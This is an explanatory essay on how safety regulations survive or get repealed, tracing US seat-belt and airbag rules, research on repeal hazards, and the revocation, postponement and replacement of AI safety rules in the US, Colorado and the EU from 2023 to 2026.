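On July 11, 1984, Dole ordered carmakers to install automatic protection in 10 per cent of their cars from September 1986 and in all cars from September 1989. Under the order, the department would drop the requirement if states with two thirds of the American population passed suitable belt-use laws by April 1, 1989. Safety groups called this the "trapdoor".

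A belt law could protect people in every car already on the road at little cost, while airbags would arrive only as people replaced their cars. The department estimated how many lives each approach would save a year compared with the situation at the time, when 12.5 per cent of people wore belts. The figures for airbags and automatic belts assume that every car has them.

| Measure | Assumed belt use | Lives saved a year |
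|---|---|---|
| Airbags with lap and shoulder belts | 12.5% | 4,570–9,110 |
| Automatic belts | 20% | 520–980 |
| Automatic belts | 70% | 5,030–7,510 |
| Belt laws in every state | 40% | 2,830–3,590 |
| Belt laws in every state | 70% | 5,920–7,510 |

Insurers asked why the country could not have both automatic restraints and seat belt laws. The department answered that consumers might resist automatic restraints, and that states had more reason to pass belt laws if the laws could replace the federal requirement.

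To count towards the two thirds, a law had to meet seven criteria. It had to cover people in the outer front seats, allow only medical exemptions, and set a fine of at least $25. It also had to let courts reduce the damages paid to unbelted victims. The state had to educate the public, evaluate the law, and bring it into effect by September 1989.

To encourage airbags, Dole let manufacturers count a car as one and a half cars towards their phase-in quota if it protected its driver with something other than an automatic belt.

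### How both sides came to campaign for belt laws

In the late 1970s Claybrook asked state governors about passing belt laws, and all were discouraging. New York passed the first one shortly before Dole announced her decision. The carmakers then founded Traffic Safety Now to lobby for belt laws in other states. *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020) reports that executives from General Motors and Chrysler approached legislators in person, and that an Illinois lawmaker had not seen such heavy lobbying in a long time. By November 1985, 16 states had belt laws, and the number soon reached 27.

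Some people opposed the laws, and a Michigan legislator who introduced one received hate mail comparing him to Hitler. But some of the country's largest companies supported the laws because they wanted to avoid an expensive federal requirement.

Insurers and safety groups could not easily oppose laws that saved lives, so they campaigned for laws that failed at least one of Dole's criteria. New Jersey capped its fine at $20. Illinois prohibited courts from reducing the damages of unbelted victims. California's law had what its supporters called a "poison pill", which would cancel the law if the department counted it towards the two thirds. A lawyer at State Farm's law firm said the firm had brought the idea to California. Under Massachusetts's law, the state would require automatic protection itself if the federal rule ended.

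State Farm also challenged the clause that would end the federal requirement if enough people lived in states with qualifying seat belt laws. In September 1986 the judges said it was too early to decide, but noted that states with half the population had already passed laws that apparently did not meet the criteria. By the April 1989 deadline, too few people were covered by qualifying laws, so the federal requirement stayed. If the laws those states passed had met all seven criteria, the department might well have dropped the requirement.

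By the time Traffic Safety Now closed in 1992, belt laws covered 93 per cent of the population. The timing strongly suggests that Dole's bargain caused many of these laws, since years of earlier efforts had failed. NHTSA's survey of 19 cities found 39 per cent of people wearing belts in the first half of 1986 and 42 per cent a year later.

The compromises weakened the laws, however. At the end of 1986 only 8 of 25 states with belt laws let police stop a car just because someone was unbelted. In the others, police could enforce the belt law only after stopping the car for another offence. In 2002 belt use was 80 per cent in states with the stronger law and 69 per cent elsewhere. Other differences between the states may explain some of this gap.

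Voters in Massachusetts and Nebraska repealed their belt laws in 1986, but both states had belt laws again by 2002. The repeals did not spread as the helmet repeals had. One plausible reason is that Congress had not threatened to withhold highway money from states without belt laws, so it had no penalty to withdraw. Carmakers and insurers also supported belt laws, and opponents had no organisations like those of the motorcyclists. The available evidence does not show which of these factors mattered most.

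### Buyers and the redesign of airbags

Buyers did little to save the rule in the early 1980s. In a 1986 national survey that NHTSA sponsored, more than 90 per cent of people had heard of airbags, but only a third said they would pay as much for them as for a car stereo. Mercedes-Benz sold driver airbags easily in its expensive cars, but Ford offered them as an $815 option on two cheaper models and had sold only 749 cars with them by February 1987.

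Ford wanted to go further but said it could not yet make passenger airbags safe, particularly for children sitting too close to them. In 1986 it asked NHTSA to keep accepting cars with an airbag for the driver and an ordinary belt for the passenger. Ford warned that airbags would otherwise disappear, because its engineers could not solve these problems before the deadline. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supported the request but proposed a time limit, and NHTSA allowed the arrangement until September 1993. Claybrook objected that Ford was exaggerating the problem to protect its profits.

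The concession kept the rule in place and gave its former opponents a workable way to comply. In 1988 Chrysler announced that it would make driver airbags standard equipment. Its chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had complained about airbags to President Nixon in 1971.

In March 1990 two Chryslers with airbags collided head-on in Virginia, and both drivers walked away, though only one was wearing a seat belt. Chrysler advertised the crash heavily. Sales of new cars with driver airbags rose from about 500,000 in the 1989 model year to more than 2.3 million in 1990. Automatic seat belts became less common because people found them cumbersome and unreliable. By the 1994 model year, 91 per cent of car models had airbags.

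Consumer demand helps to explain why carmakers stopped fighting the rule after 1990, but it came too late to explain how the rule survived until then. It is less clear whether airbags would have spread without a mandate. They later spread in Europe, where no government required them. But Albaum attributes this to favourable experience in the United States, and American airbag suppliers had been close to collapse in 1981 for lack of orders.

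The department had acknowledged in 1984 that it could not promise airbags would never injure or kill a child. It said the danger was mainly to children under three, and expected better sensors and child seat laws to reduce it. In the 1990s, passenger airbags killed children and some small adults. These deaths could have been grounds for repeal, since a device the government had promoted was killing people it was supposed to protect.

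Carmakers joined insurers and safety groups in telling parents to put children in the back seat, and in developing standards for less dangerous airbags. By then they were selling airbags as a reason to buy their cars, which probably made them more willing to fix the design than to attack the rule. The George W. Bush administration, which generally favoured deregulation, left the existing airbag standards alone.

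### Britain's long debate and trial period

The British belt law took longer to pass but met less resistance afterwards. Attempts to pass it began in 1973 and repeatedly ran into elections, party divisions and parliamentary delay. Governments treated belts as a matter of conscience, like abortion, and let members vote as they wished. About 60 per cent usually voted in favour, but a bill without government backing could still run out of time. William Rodgers, a Labour transport secretary, proposed letting people opt out on principle, but colleagues disliked the idea of a law people could choose not to obey.

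By the mid-1970s, a British seat belt law had broad support outside Parliament. Almost all medical, safety and motoring organisations favoured one, and between 60 and 75 per cent of the public said they would accept it. Most of Britain's European neighbours passed similar laws during these years. Weston argues that repeated debate and these foreign examples made a British law seem inevitable.

Parliament finally approved compulsory seat belts in the Transport Act 1981. Norman Fowler, the minister responsible for bringing the law into effect, firmly opposed it and had looked into alternatives such as audible reminders and airbags. But members had voted for a belt law three times in less than two years. The prime minister's office also wanted action on road safety and lower health spending, and a belt law cost the government almost nothing.

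The law took effect on January 31, 1983, for a three-year trial period. This was a form of sunset clause, a provision that ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. In 1986 Parliament voted to make the law permanent.

A trial can make a contested law easier to accept, because doubtful legislators know they will vote again after seeing how it works. But supporters then risk losing the second vote. The trial may have helped the British law last, but the law had a parliamentary majority and wide public support before the trial began.

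## What studies of many laws show about repeal

Historians write about the interlock and the national speed limit because Congress abolished them. Rules that people complained about for a year and then accepted get much less attention. Famous repeals are therefore a poor guide to how often and why rules fail.

Suppose that 100 rules inconvenience people every day and that legislators repeal five of them. Someone who studies only those five will find that daily inconvenience preceded every repeal, and may conclude that such rules cannot last, even though 95 of them did. To find out whether inconvenience makes repeal more likely, a researcher must also study the 95 that remained and rules that inconvenience nobody.

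Memory can also make government programmes seem more durable than they are. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that people think programmes are immortal because they look at Social Security and not at the programmes that died. An early study by Herbert Kaufman had a similar flaw. It examined 421 federal agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 and found that only 27 had ended. Lewis (2002) points out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that this sample left out every agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973.

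### The hazard of repeal

Studies that include the survivors usually estimate a hazard. The hazard of repeal is the chance that a law still in force at the start of a year comes to an end during that year. If the hazard stays constant at h, the share of laws that survive for t years is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

A hazard of 5 per cent sounds small, but it leaves only about 60 per cent of laws after ten years, because 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.60. These figures are illustrations and do not describe any particular set of laws:

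| Yearly hazard | Surviving after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

Real hazards change from year to year. If the hazard is 5 per cent in eight years of a decade but 15 per cent in the two years when a new party takes power, the share of laws that survive the decade is 0.95^8 × 0.85^2, or about 48 per cent, whatever the order of the years. But if power changes hands straight after enactment, a new law faces a high-hazard year before it has had time to gain supporters.

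### How agencies and programmes end

Lewis used the federal government's own manual, which lists abolished agencies as well as current ones. Of 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 251 (59 per cent) had ended by 1997. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59 per cent, but Lewis's article gives 62. The data cover about 6,500 agency-years, so on average an agency had roughly a 4 per cent chance of ending in any year.

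An agency's work often continues after the agency ends, though. Lewis also counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even when its staff and some of its functions continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. Agencies probably disappear more often than the legal duties they administer.

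Lewis used a Cox model to estimate how much each circumstance multiplies the hazard, without assuming how the hazard changes as an agency ages. The hazard was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began, and about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency.

Agencies were most at risk of termination when they had begun under one party's full control and then came under the other's. Lewis puts the increase in the hazard at 236 per cent by adding the separate effects. But effects in a Cox model multiply, so the published coefficients imply a hazard nearly five times as high as without any of these conditions.

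Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. One reason is that abolishing them takes an act of Congress. But Congress may also be more willing to write a statute for an agency that already has broad support, so the legal form may not explain the whole difference.

Spending programmes seem to last longer than agencies. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. In Patashnik's summary, a programme had, in each of its first ten years, about a 1 per cent chance of ending outright and a 4 to 5 per cent chance of either ending or changing in some important way. At those rates, about 10 per cent of programmes would end within a decade, and between a third and two fifths would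 either end or change importantly.

About 15 per cent of programmes ended within 20 years. At a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, 18 per cent would have ended, so the risk apparently fell after the early years. Programmes changed or ended more often when control of Congress switched parties. Terminations spiked in the first year of the Reagan administration, when NHTSA also rescinded its passive restraint rule.

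### When Congress repeals laws

No government publication lists repeals, so Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead compiled their own list from newspapers and reference books. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015), they count 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, about 1.3 per two-year Congress, and then model how long laws survived before repeal.

*Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015) found that repeal was most likely when the majority party was united and had recently returned from a long period in the minority. Such a party has a backlog of laws it wants to undo. The two conditions reinforce each other. When Republicans took both chambers in 1995, a one-standard-deviation increase in the party's unity raised the estimated probability of repeal by 208 per cent. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater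 unity had no effect. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended.

Most attempts at repeal fail. For a later book, Ragusa and Birkhead classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years, and bills to repeal a law were the least likely of five types to pass either chamber. Ragusa argues in *Undoing Past Policies* that repeal is harder because it offers only a choice between the current law and what came before, while someone writing a new law can adjust it to win votes. The party that passed the law will also defend it to deny its rival a victory.

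Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that Congress repeals laws in order to correct defective ones. If they are right, repeal by Congress is weak evidence of a rule's merit or lack of it. But defects in laws are hard to measure across subjects as different as taxes and immigration, so their model may have missed some repeals that did fix problems.

The road-safety cases only partly fit the partisan pattern. A newly elected Republican majority abolished the speed limit and the second helmet penalty in 1995, and Ragusa lists the speed limit among the landmark repeals of that period. But Congress banned the interlock in 1974 and dropped the first helmet penalty in 1976, and neither change came just after a new party had taken over Congress or the White House. Party turnover makes repeal more likely, but angry voters or a well-organised lobby can bring about repeal without it.

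### Whether laws become safer with age

According to Ragusa, the probability of repeal peaks within about ten years of enactment and then drops sharply. Older laws can still be repealed, as when Congress abolished the national speed limit after 21 years.

In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) studied US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that an agency's risk of being abolished first rises and then falls. They argue that politicians abolish an agency only after learning how it performs, which gives new agencies a period of grace. An older view held that the risk declines from the start.

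The later fall in the risk of repeal is usually taken to mean that laws become harder to repeal as they age, but it could also happen because the weakest laws are repealed first. If half of all laws had a constant annual risk of repeal of 10 per cent and the other half 1 per cent, the average risk would start at 5.5 per cent. After ten years, most of the high-risk laws would be gone and the average among the survivors would be about 3.5 per cent, even though no law had become safer.

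Both processes probably operate, but they have different implications. If laws become harder to repeal as they age, supporters who can protect a rule through its first ten years will have made it more secure. But a vulnerable rule will be just as vulnerable in its eleventh year if the only reason older laws last is that weak ones are repealed early.

### Whether compromises last

Patashnik also cites Ragusa and Birkhead's finding that a bill supported by the whole majority party is more likely to face repeal than one supported by half of each party. Parties are good at mobilising opposition, and those that voted against a law may still resent it when they return to power.

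*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) reports what looks like the opposite result. Judged by whether Congress later amended them, major laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. Amendment was more likely if a law had passed under divided government or while the House and Senate were ideologically far apart. Later political conditions and court decisions also affected the likelihood of amendment.

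Both findings can be true because amendment and repeal are different events. An amendment can strengthen a law or weaken it while leaving its core duty in place. A plausible explanation is that compromises contain awkward provisions that later legislators want to change, but give neither party much reason to abolish the whole law. A unified majority can write the law it wants and make it hard to alter, but the other party may then campaign to remove it. Supporters of a safety mandate who seek votes from both parties should probably expect more amendments and a lower risk of repeal.

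### How laws create their own supporters

Policy feedback is the way a law in force creates supporters or opponents who affect its survival. Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* argues that passing a law only begins the struggle over it, since its opponents can regroup and the majority that passed it will eventually lose power. Durable reforms change the political situation later governments inherit.

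Lasting reforms survive partly because they give new groups a stake in the law and lead businesses or consumers to make investments that would lose value if the law ended. Some also weaken or divide their opponents, or remove the institutions through which those opponents exercised power. Airbags had created support of the first kind by the 1990s, when carmakers were using them to attract buyers.

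Patashnik and Kent Weaver think policymakers can often predict which laws will run into trouble. A law is at risk if it imposes large, immediate losses on a particular group while spreading its benefits thinly across many people. Motorcycle helmet laws fit this description closely.

The timing of a law's benefits also matters. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which expanded health insurance, had visible drawbacks early, including the cancellation of some insurance plans, while some of its main benefits did not begin for three or four years. Patashnik gives this as one reason the law struggled politically at first.

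He puts less weight on opinion polls from the time a law passes, because most people have not yet experienced its effects. Organised groups know early what they will gain or lose from a law, and he thinks their support matters most in the long run. The repeal of popular helmet laws fits this view.

### When feedback fails or destroys a law

Patashnik later paid more attention to laws that strengthen their opponents. In *Countermobilization* (2023), he argues that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses, overreach, or threaten arrangements people are strongly attached to.

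The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act is an extreme example. It gave older Americans more protection against large medical bills, but paid for this partly through an extra charge on the better-off among them. Many of them protested, and some of the law's angriest opponents were people who were supposed to become its defenders. Congress repealed the act in 1989, a year after passing it. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* notes that this repeal does not meet all of Ragusa's conditions.

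Opponents more often remove part of a law than repeal all of it. The Affordable Care Act survived a repeal attempt in 2017, but Congress cut the penalty for going without health insurance to zero. The insurance requirement resembled a safety mandate more than the rest of the act did, because it placed a duty on individuals and enforced it with a penalty. The ban on charging people more for existing medical conditions had been popular from the start, and it remained.

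Scheffler (2024) points out that several other important provisions of the Affordable Care Act have also disappeared, some before they took effect. Scheffler partly blames a trade-off between getting a law enacted and making it hard to undo. A survival study that recorded only whether the act still existed would count it as a success despite these losses.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, a climate and energy law, shows that large benefits do not guarantee political support. Official projections put its tax incentives and grants at up to $730 billion over a decade, according to the Smith School's *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (2025). After the 2024 election, Ragusa thought the law had a good chance of surviving. Companies stood to lose billions, and 18 House Republicans whose districts benefited had asked their leaders not to repeal its energy tax credits "prematurely".

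Congress repealed part of the law in 2025 anyway. The Spokesman-Review reported that Republicans represented 17 of the 20 districts due to receive the most investment from one of the law's manufacturing credits. All 17 voted for the bill that scaled back the law's incentives. Ragusa had predicted only that wholesale repeal would be difficult, and warned that Congress can undo a law by amending or defunding it. Still, local benefits protected the law less than he expected.

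One reason may be that voters did not connect new factories with the law. Harvard FAS, describing research by Tingley and co-authors, reports that President Joe Biden was more likely to credit a different law, on infrastructure, for such investments. The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* also points to weak political mobilisation among the workers who benefited. Pike (2025) compared places where local investments had progressed to different stages by the November 2024 election and found no general effect on votes, although some communities under particular pressure shifted towards the Democrats by two or three percentage points.

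The law was also less than three years old and had passed on a party-line vote. Both facts made it vulnerable to repeal, according to studies of many laws, including Ragusa and Birkhead's own.

### Safety rules and new technology

None of these studies isolates safety mandates, so their estimates of repeal risk should not be read as forecasts for them. People who receive money from a spending programme know they are receiving it, while most people helped by a safety rule never learn that it prevented their injury. Patashnik makes a similar point about public health regulations, which struggle to attract a broad coalition even when they greatly reduce disease. This suggests that safety rules are more fragile than spending programmes. But many safety rules cost the government little, so a legislature looking for savings has less reason to repeal them.

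The studies also focus on the federal government and on formal changes. Most helmet-law repeals happened in state legislatures, which Ragusa and Birkhead did not cover. Their count of repeals leaves out regulations that agencies rescind and rules that officials stop enforcing. A speed limit with only a $5 fine would still count as a surviving law.

A law can also lose its effect without anyone repealing it. Galvin and Hacker study policy drift, in which a policy's results change because nobody updates its rules as circumstances change. They trace its political consequences in areas including labour law, health care and welfare, and argue that drift can create supporters and opponents just as a new law does.

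Drift is a particular danger for rules about fast-changing technology. The finding that laws are most vulnerable in their first ten years comes from laws on subjects such as taxes, banking and welfare, and may not hold where the regulated product changes every few months. An AI safety rule could become obsolete well before the ten years are over, and its supporters would then have to reopen it while the risk of repeal was still high.

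## AI safety rules revoked, postponed and replaced, 2023 to 2026

No AI safety rule is ten years old yet. Governments have already revoked, replaced or postponed three of the most ambitious, each within about two years of adopting it. In two of those cases, they acted before any company had to comply.

### The executive order of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies to write guidelines, reports and plans, but one section placed duties on private companies. Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information.

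Companies had to tell the Department of Commerce if they were training or planning to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth as much. Developers had to report how they protected a model from theft and who held its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity. Developers did not have to pass a test or get permission before releasing a model.

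The White House said that by late January 2024 Commerce was using these powers to collect safety test results. That September the department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. A final rule would probably have stayed in force after the order ended, at least until Commerce rescinded it.

The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms that President Donald Trump revoked the AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which condemned the previous administration's "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" but gave no separate reason for ending the AI order. He rescinded 78 orders and memoranda that day, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders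 and Actions*.

The reporting duties had lasted less than 15 months, about as long as the seat belt interlock. They ended because the Republicans, whose July 2024 platform had promised to repeal the order, won the election. This fits the pattern that Lewis and others found after changes of party control. The interlock had drawn a flood of angry letters, but the reporting duties did not, because they affected only a handful of companies and no ordinary user.

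### What survived the revocation

Revoking an order doesn't automatically cancel what agencies have done under it. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a second order that required officials to review those actions and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

The companies no longer had to report, and the quarterly reporting regulation no longer had any prospect of being adopted. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could try to impose the reporting duty again.

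In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's instructions on federal agencies' own use of AI with new ones. Agencies still had to test high-impact systems before using them, assess their effects and provide for human oversight.

The government's testing body also survived. The Commerce Department had announced the US AI Safety Institute within days of the 2023 order and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement methods and technical standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to evaluate foreign AI systems, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation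 of American companies.

The testing body has survived by Lewis's definition, since it stayed in the same institute and kept testing models. But it was never a safety mandate, because companies took part voluntarily under both presidents. There was therefore no obligation on companies for the new administration to remove, and it could use the staff for its own purposes.

### Colorado passes a law and postpones it

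Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 was the first broad state law on AI. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on May 17, 2024. The law addressed discrimination, intended or not, by "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, a place at school or medical care.

Colorado's AI Act distinguished developers, who make a system, from deployers, who use one to make decisions about people. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's likely effects. They had to tell people who were dealing with an AI system that they were doing so, unless this was obvious, and explain unfavourable decisions to those affected. Only the state's Attorney General could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Baker Botts' *xAI sues to enjoin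 Colorado's AI Act before June 30 effective date*.

The duties were due to begin on February 1, 2026. Polis stated reservations when he signed the bill, and within a month he joined other state leaders in an open letter about revising it. In August 2025 the Attorney General, Phil Weiser, called the law "really problematic" and said it needed fixing. xAI (2026) later quoted his remarks against the state in court.

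That month Polis called a special session of the Colorado General Assembly, partly to fix the law. Legislators could not agree on how to fix it and passed *Senate Bill 25B-004*, which moved the law's start date to June 30, 2026. The bill's official title still said it was "to increase transparency for algorithmic systems".

### The lawsuit and the replacement

Polis then set up a working group of industry experts, business representatives and consumer advocates. The group proposed a new framework on March 17, 2026. No legislator had introduced it as a bill by April 9, when xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued.

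xAI brought four constitutional claims. One was that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by forcing the company to change Grok's training, instructions and answers to fit the state's views. On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law denied people equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups. The law also exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which the department considered a licence to discriminate. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department had never before intervened in a case against a state's AI rules.

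On the same day, all three parties asked the court to pause the case because the legislature might soon change the law. StateScoop reports that Weiser said in the request that he would not enforce the law until his office had finished writing rules for it.

Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, 20 days after the Justice Department's intervention and before any court had ruled on the constitutional claims. *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law*, by EPIC, a privacy group that favours state regulation, notes that the replacement removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged and may leave little of the case to decide.

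The order of events suggests that the lawsuit played only a limited part in the repeal. State leaders had wanted to revise the law since 2024, and the working group had finished its proposal three weeks before xAI sued. The suit and the approaching start date probably added urgency. The repeal also did not result from a change of party, as the revocation of the federal order did. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship throughout, and Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored the original law, the postponement and the replacement.

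### What the replacement dropped and kept

The duties below come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* and from *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, a client guide by the law firm Davis Polk that compares the bill with the 2024 law.

| Duty | 2024 law | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
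| Run a risk-management programme | Deployers | Dropped |
| Assess a system's likely effects | Deployers | Dropped |
| Tell people that AI is in use | Whenever they deal with an AI system, unless obvious | Only when a system materially influences an important decision about them |
| Explain an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, the role of AI, and the data used | The decision and the system's role within 30 days; details of the data on request |
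| Let people correct their data | Yes | Kept |
| Offer a human review | Where technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Give deployers information about the system | Developers | Kept, in a shorter form |
| Keep records of compliance for three years | Narrower requirement | Developers and deployers |

The 2024 law required a company to look for bias before anyone was harmed. The replacement drops that duty. Instead, a rejected applicant learns afterwards that a system was involved and can ask a person to look again. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and a company cannot excuse itself by blaming the software, but applicants have little means of detecting bias themselves.

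The replacement is stronger in a few places. Davis Polk points out that it covers decisions that merely relate to someone's access to a service, whereas the 2024 law covered only decisions that significantly affected that access. The replacement also divides liability for discrimination between developer and deployer according to fault, and it voids contracts that make one pay for the other's violations.

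The Attorney General remains the only enforcer. Until 2030, the office must normally give a company 60 days to correct any correctable violation before taking action. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

Some press accounts describe duties that no longer exist. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, wrote that deployers would still have to run risk-management programmes and conduct impact assessments, but the signed text requires neither.

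### Six months on paper

The replacement's final sections delay almost the whole act, including the repeal of the 2024 text, until January 1, 2027. But the act did not change the old law's start date of June 30, 2026, so on a literal reading, the original duties took effect that day and will last for six months.

The Colorado Department of Law (2026), which Weiser heads, seems to read the act the same way. In August it still cited a rulemaking power "as enacted by SB24-205", from a section that the replacement will overwrite in January. This made no practical difference to companies, because only Weiser could enforce the old duties and he had said he would not. Colorado has apparently had the strictest general AI law in the country for half a year without applying any of it.

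In *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the department sought informal advice on the new law, including what would count as "meaningful" human review and how far a system must affect a decision before the duties apply. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, Weiser published draft rules on August 11 and scheduled a hearing for October 26. The legislature told him to adopt final rules by January 1. Davis Polk treats the law's start date as conditional on his doing so, but the signed text contains no such condition.

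In the same month it narrowed the general law, the legislature passed a law on chatbots. From January 2027, operators must estimate users' ages, tell users they are talking to an AI, and have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. They must also take steps to stop chatbots from showing minors sexual material or encouraging them to become emotionally dependent. The legislature was evidently still willing to regulate AI when the harm was specific and the victims were children.

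Other states have moved from prevention towards disclosure. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) found that states regulating AI in employment were turning away from compulsory bias audits and instead requiring employers to notify workers. Connecticut passed its own law in June 2026, and the law's duties start in stages from October 2026 to October 2027.

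### The European Union moves its deadlines

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, with start dates spread over three years. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025, and duties on makers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The heaviest duties, those on high-risk systems, were to apply later.

The high-risk category overlaps with Colorado's. It includes systems used in hiring, education, credit, policing and border control, as well as AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts. Providers must manage risks throughout a system's life, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight, and show that the system meets the requirements before they sell it.

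European standards bodies were supposed to write technical standards telling companies how to comply, but they fell behind schedule. In November 2025 the European Commission cited this delay when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital rules. The part on AI entered into force on July 27, 2026, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first group of high-risk duties would have begun six days later.

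| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

The same amendment added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), a little over four months after the amendment entered into force.

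Minnesota's ban on nudification technology took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that a federal court refused in September to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the bill before suing. The court did not decide whether the ban violates free speech, and xAI has appealed.

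There was a good case for delaying the European duties, because a company can't easily prove that it meets a standard that hasn't been written yet. Colorado's legislators, by contrast, delayed their law in August 2025 because they disagreed about what it should say. Both delays leave the duties open to further change before they take effect. The European institutions have already moved one deadline in its final week, which gives companies some reason to put off preparing for the next one.

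### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so state laws are the main rules in the United States. Opponents have therefore tried to remove many of them at once through federal preemption.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate's version made the ban a condition of federal broadband money, so states that regulated AI would lose some funds. This condition would have made states give up some safety rules, whereas Congress had used highway money in the 1960s to make states adopt them. The Senate removed the provision on July 1, 2025, by a vote of 99 to 1.

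EPIC notes that Polis had publicly supported the ban even though his state's law was one of its main targets. Forty attorneys general, including Weiser, opposed the ban.

Despite the size of the vote, Republicans were again looking by November for a bill that could carry a ban on enforcing state AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. When that failed too, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and told Commerce to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* describes the order as a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially preempting state AI laws. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's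 algorithmic discrimination law* treats the Colorado case as part of this campaign, along with a legislative framework that the White House issued in March 2026.

EPIC maintains that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested each federal move since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order alone, but its claim about agencies depends on whether any existing statute gives one such power over AI.

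Lawsuits are another way to reach the same result. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, suggests that the Justice Department's intervention could be the start of an effort to preempt state laws through litigation. These lawsuits have had modest success in court so far. xAI lost its first round in Minnesota and failed to get an injunction against a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. It has appealed the California decision too. The Colorado suit was paused, and the state then gave up many of the disputed provisions without a court ruling.

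In June 2026 the effort in Congress became bipartisan. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would for three years override state laws on the development of AI (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). The draft would also write existing federal programmes into statute (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

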